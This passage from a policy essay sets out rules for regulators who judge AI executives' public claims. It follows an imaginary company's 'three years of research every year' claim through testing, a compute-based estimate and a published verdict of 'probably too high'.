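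Penalties could still make executives more cautious than is good for the public. A chief executive who honestly fears that AI will soon cause mass unemployment should say so, even without much evidence, and shouldn't risk a fine for it. Governments should therefore penalize only false records and measurements, and leave forecasts to public scoring. They should also let companies report worries to regulators in confidence, without treating a warning as an admission that a product is unsafe. Some executives will keep quiet anyway to protect their reputations, and no rule can entirely prevent that.

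### One claim from announcement to verdict

Suppose these rules exist, and on 1 March the head of an imaginary AI company tells a conference, "With AI, we now do three years of research every year."

The regulator assigns an evaluator, who saves the recording and asks the company what it means by research, what period it is using for comparison, and how much of the gain it attributes to AI. The company replies that it means the improvement in its models over the past six months compared with 2025, and that AI caused all of the gain.

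On 15 March, before seeing any internal data, the evaluator publishes the rule it will use to judge the claim. The claim is "about right" if the best estimate of the research speed-up is between 2.4 and 3.6. It is "too high" if the whole range of estimates is below 3, and "probably too high" if the best estimate is below 2.4 but the range reaches 3.

The company's own index shows that its models gained 10 points in 2025 and 11 points in the past six months. The recent rate is 22 points a year, or 2.2 times the 2025 rate, so the claim already looks doubtful. The evaluator then tests the same models on private questions and finds a gain of only 8 points in six months, with a range of 6 to 10, so the best estimate is 16 points a year.

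Some of those points came from extra hardware. The company's confidential account shows that its training compute grew 5× in 2025 but has since grown at a rate of 8× a year. If its methods became 3× as efficient in 2025, its effective compute grew 15× that year and brought 10 points. Assume that each further multiplication by 15 brings another 10 points. Then 16 points a year requires effective compute to grow by

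15^1.6 ≈ 76× a year

Hardware accounted for 8× of this, so better methods accounted for about 9.5×. Methods therefore improved about 2.05 times as fast as in 2025 (ln 9.5 / ln 3). The same calculation gives 1.1 for the lowest test result and 3.0 for the highest.

The evaluator also learns that the company has expanded its research staff by 50% since 2025. In interviews, staff disagree about how much of the gain came from AI rather than the new hires, so the evidence doesn't support the company's answer that AI caused all of it.

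On 17 May, eleven weeks after the speech, the evaluator publishes its verdict, "probably too high", along with a best estimate of 2, a range of 1.1 to 3.0 and the company's reply. The compute figures stay with the regulator. If the company told investors "three" but wrote "two" in its risk report, the regulator asks it to explain the difference and can pass the file to the SEC. The chief executive may keep saying "three years", but any official document that quotes the phrase must include the evaluator's estimate next to it.
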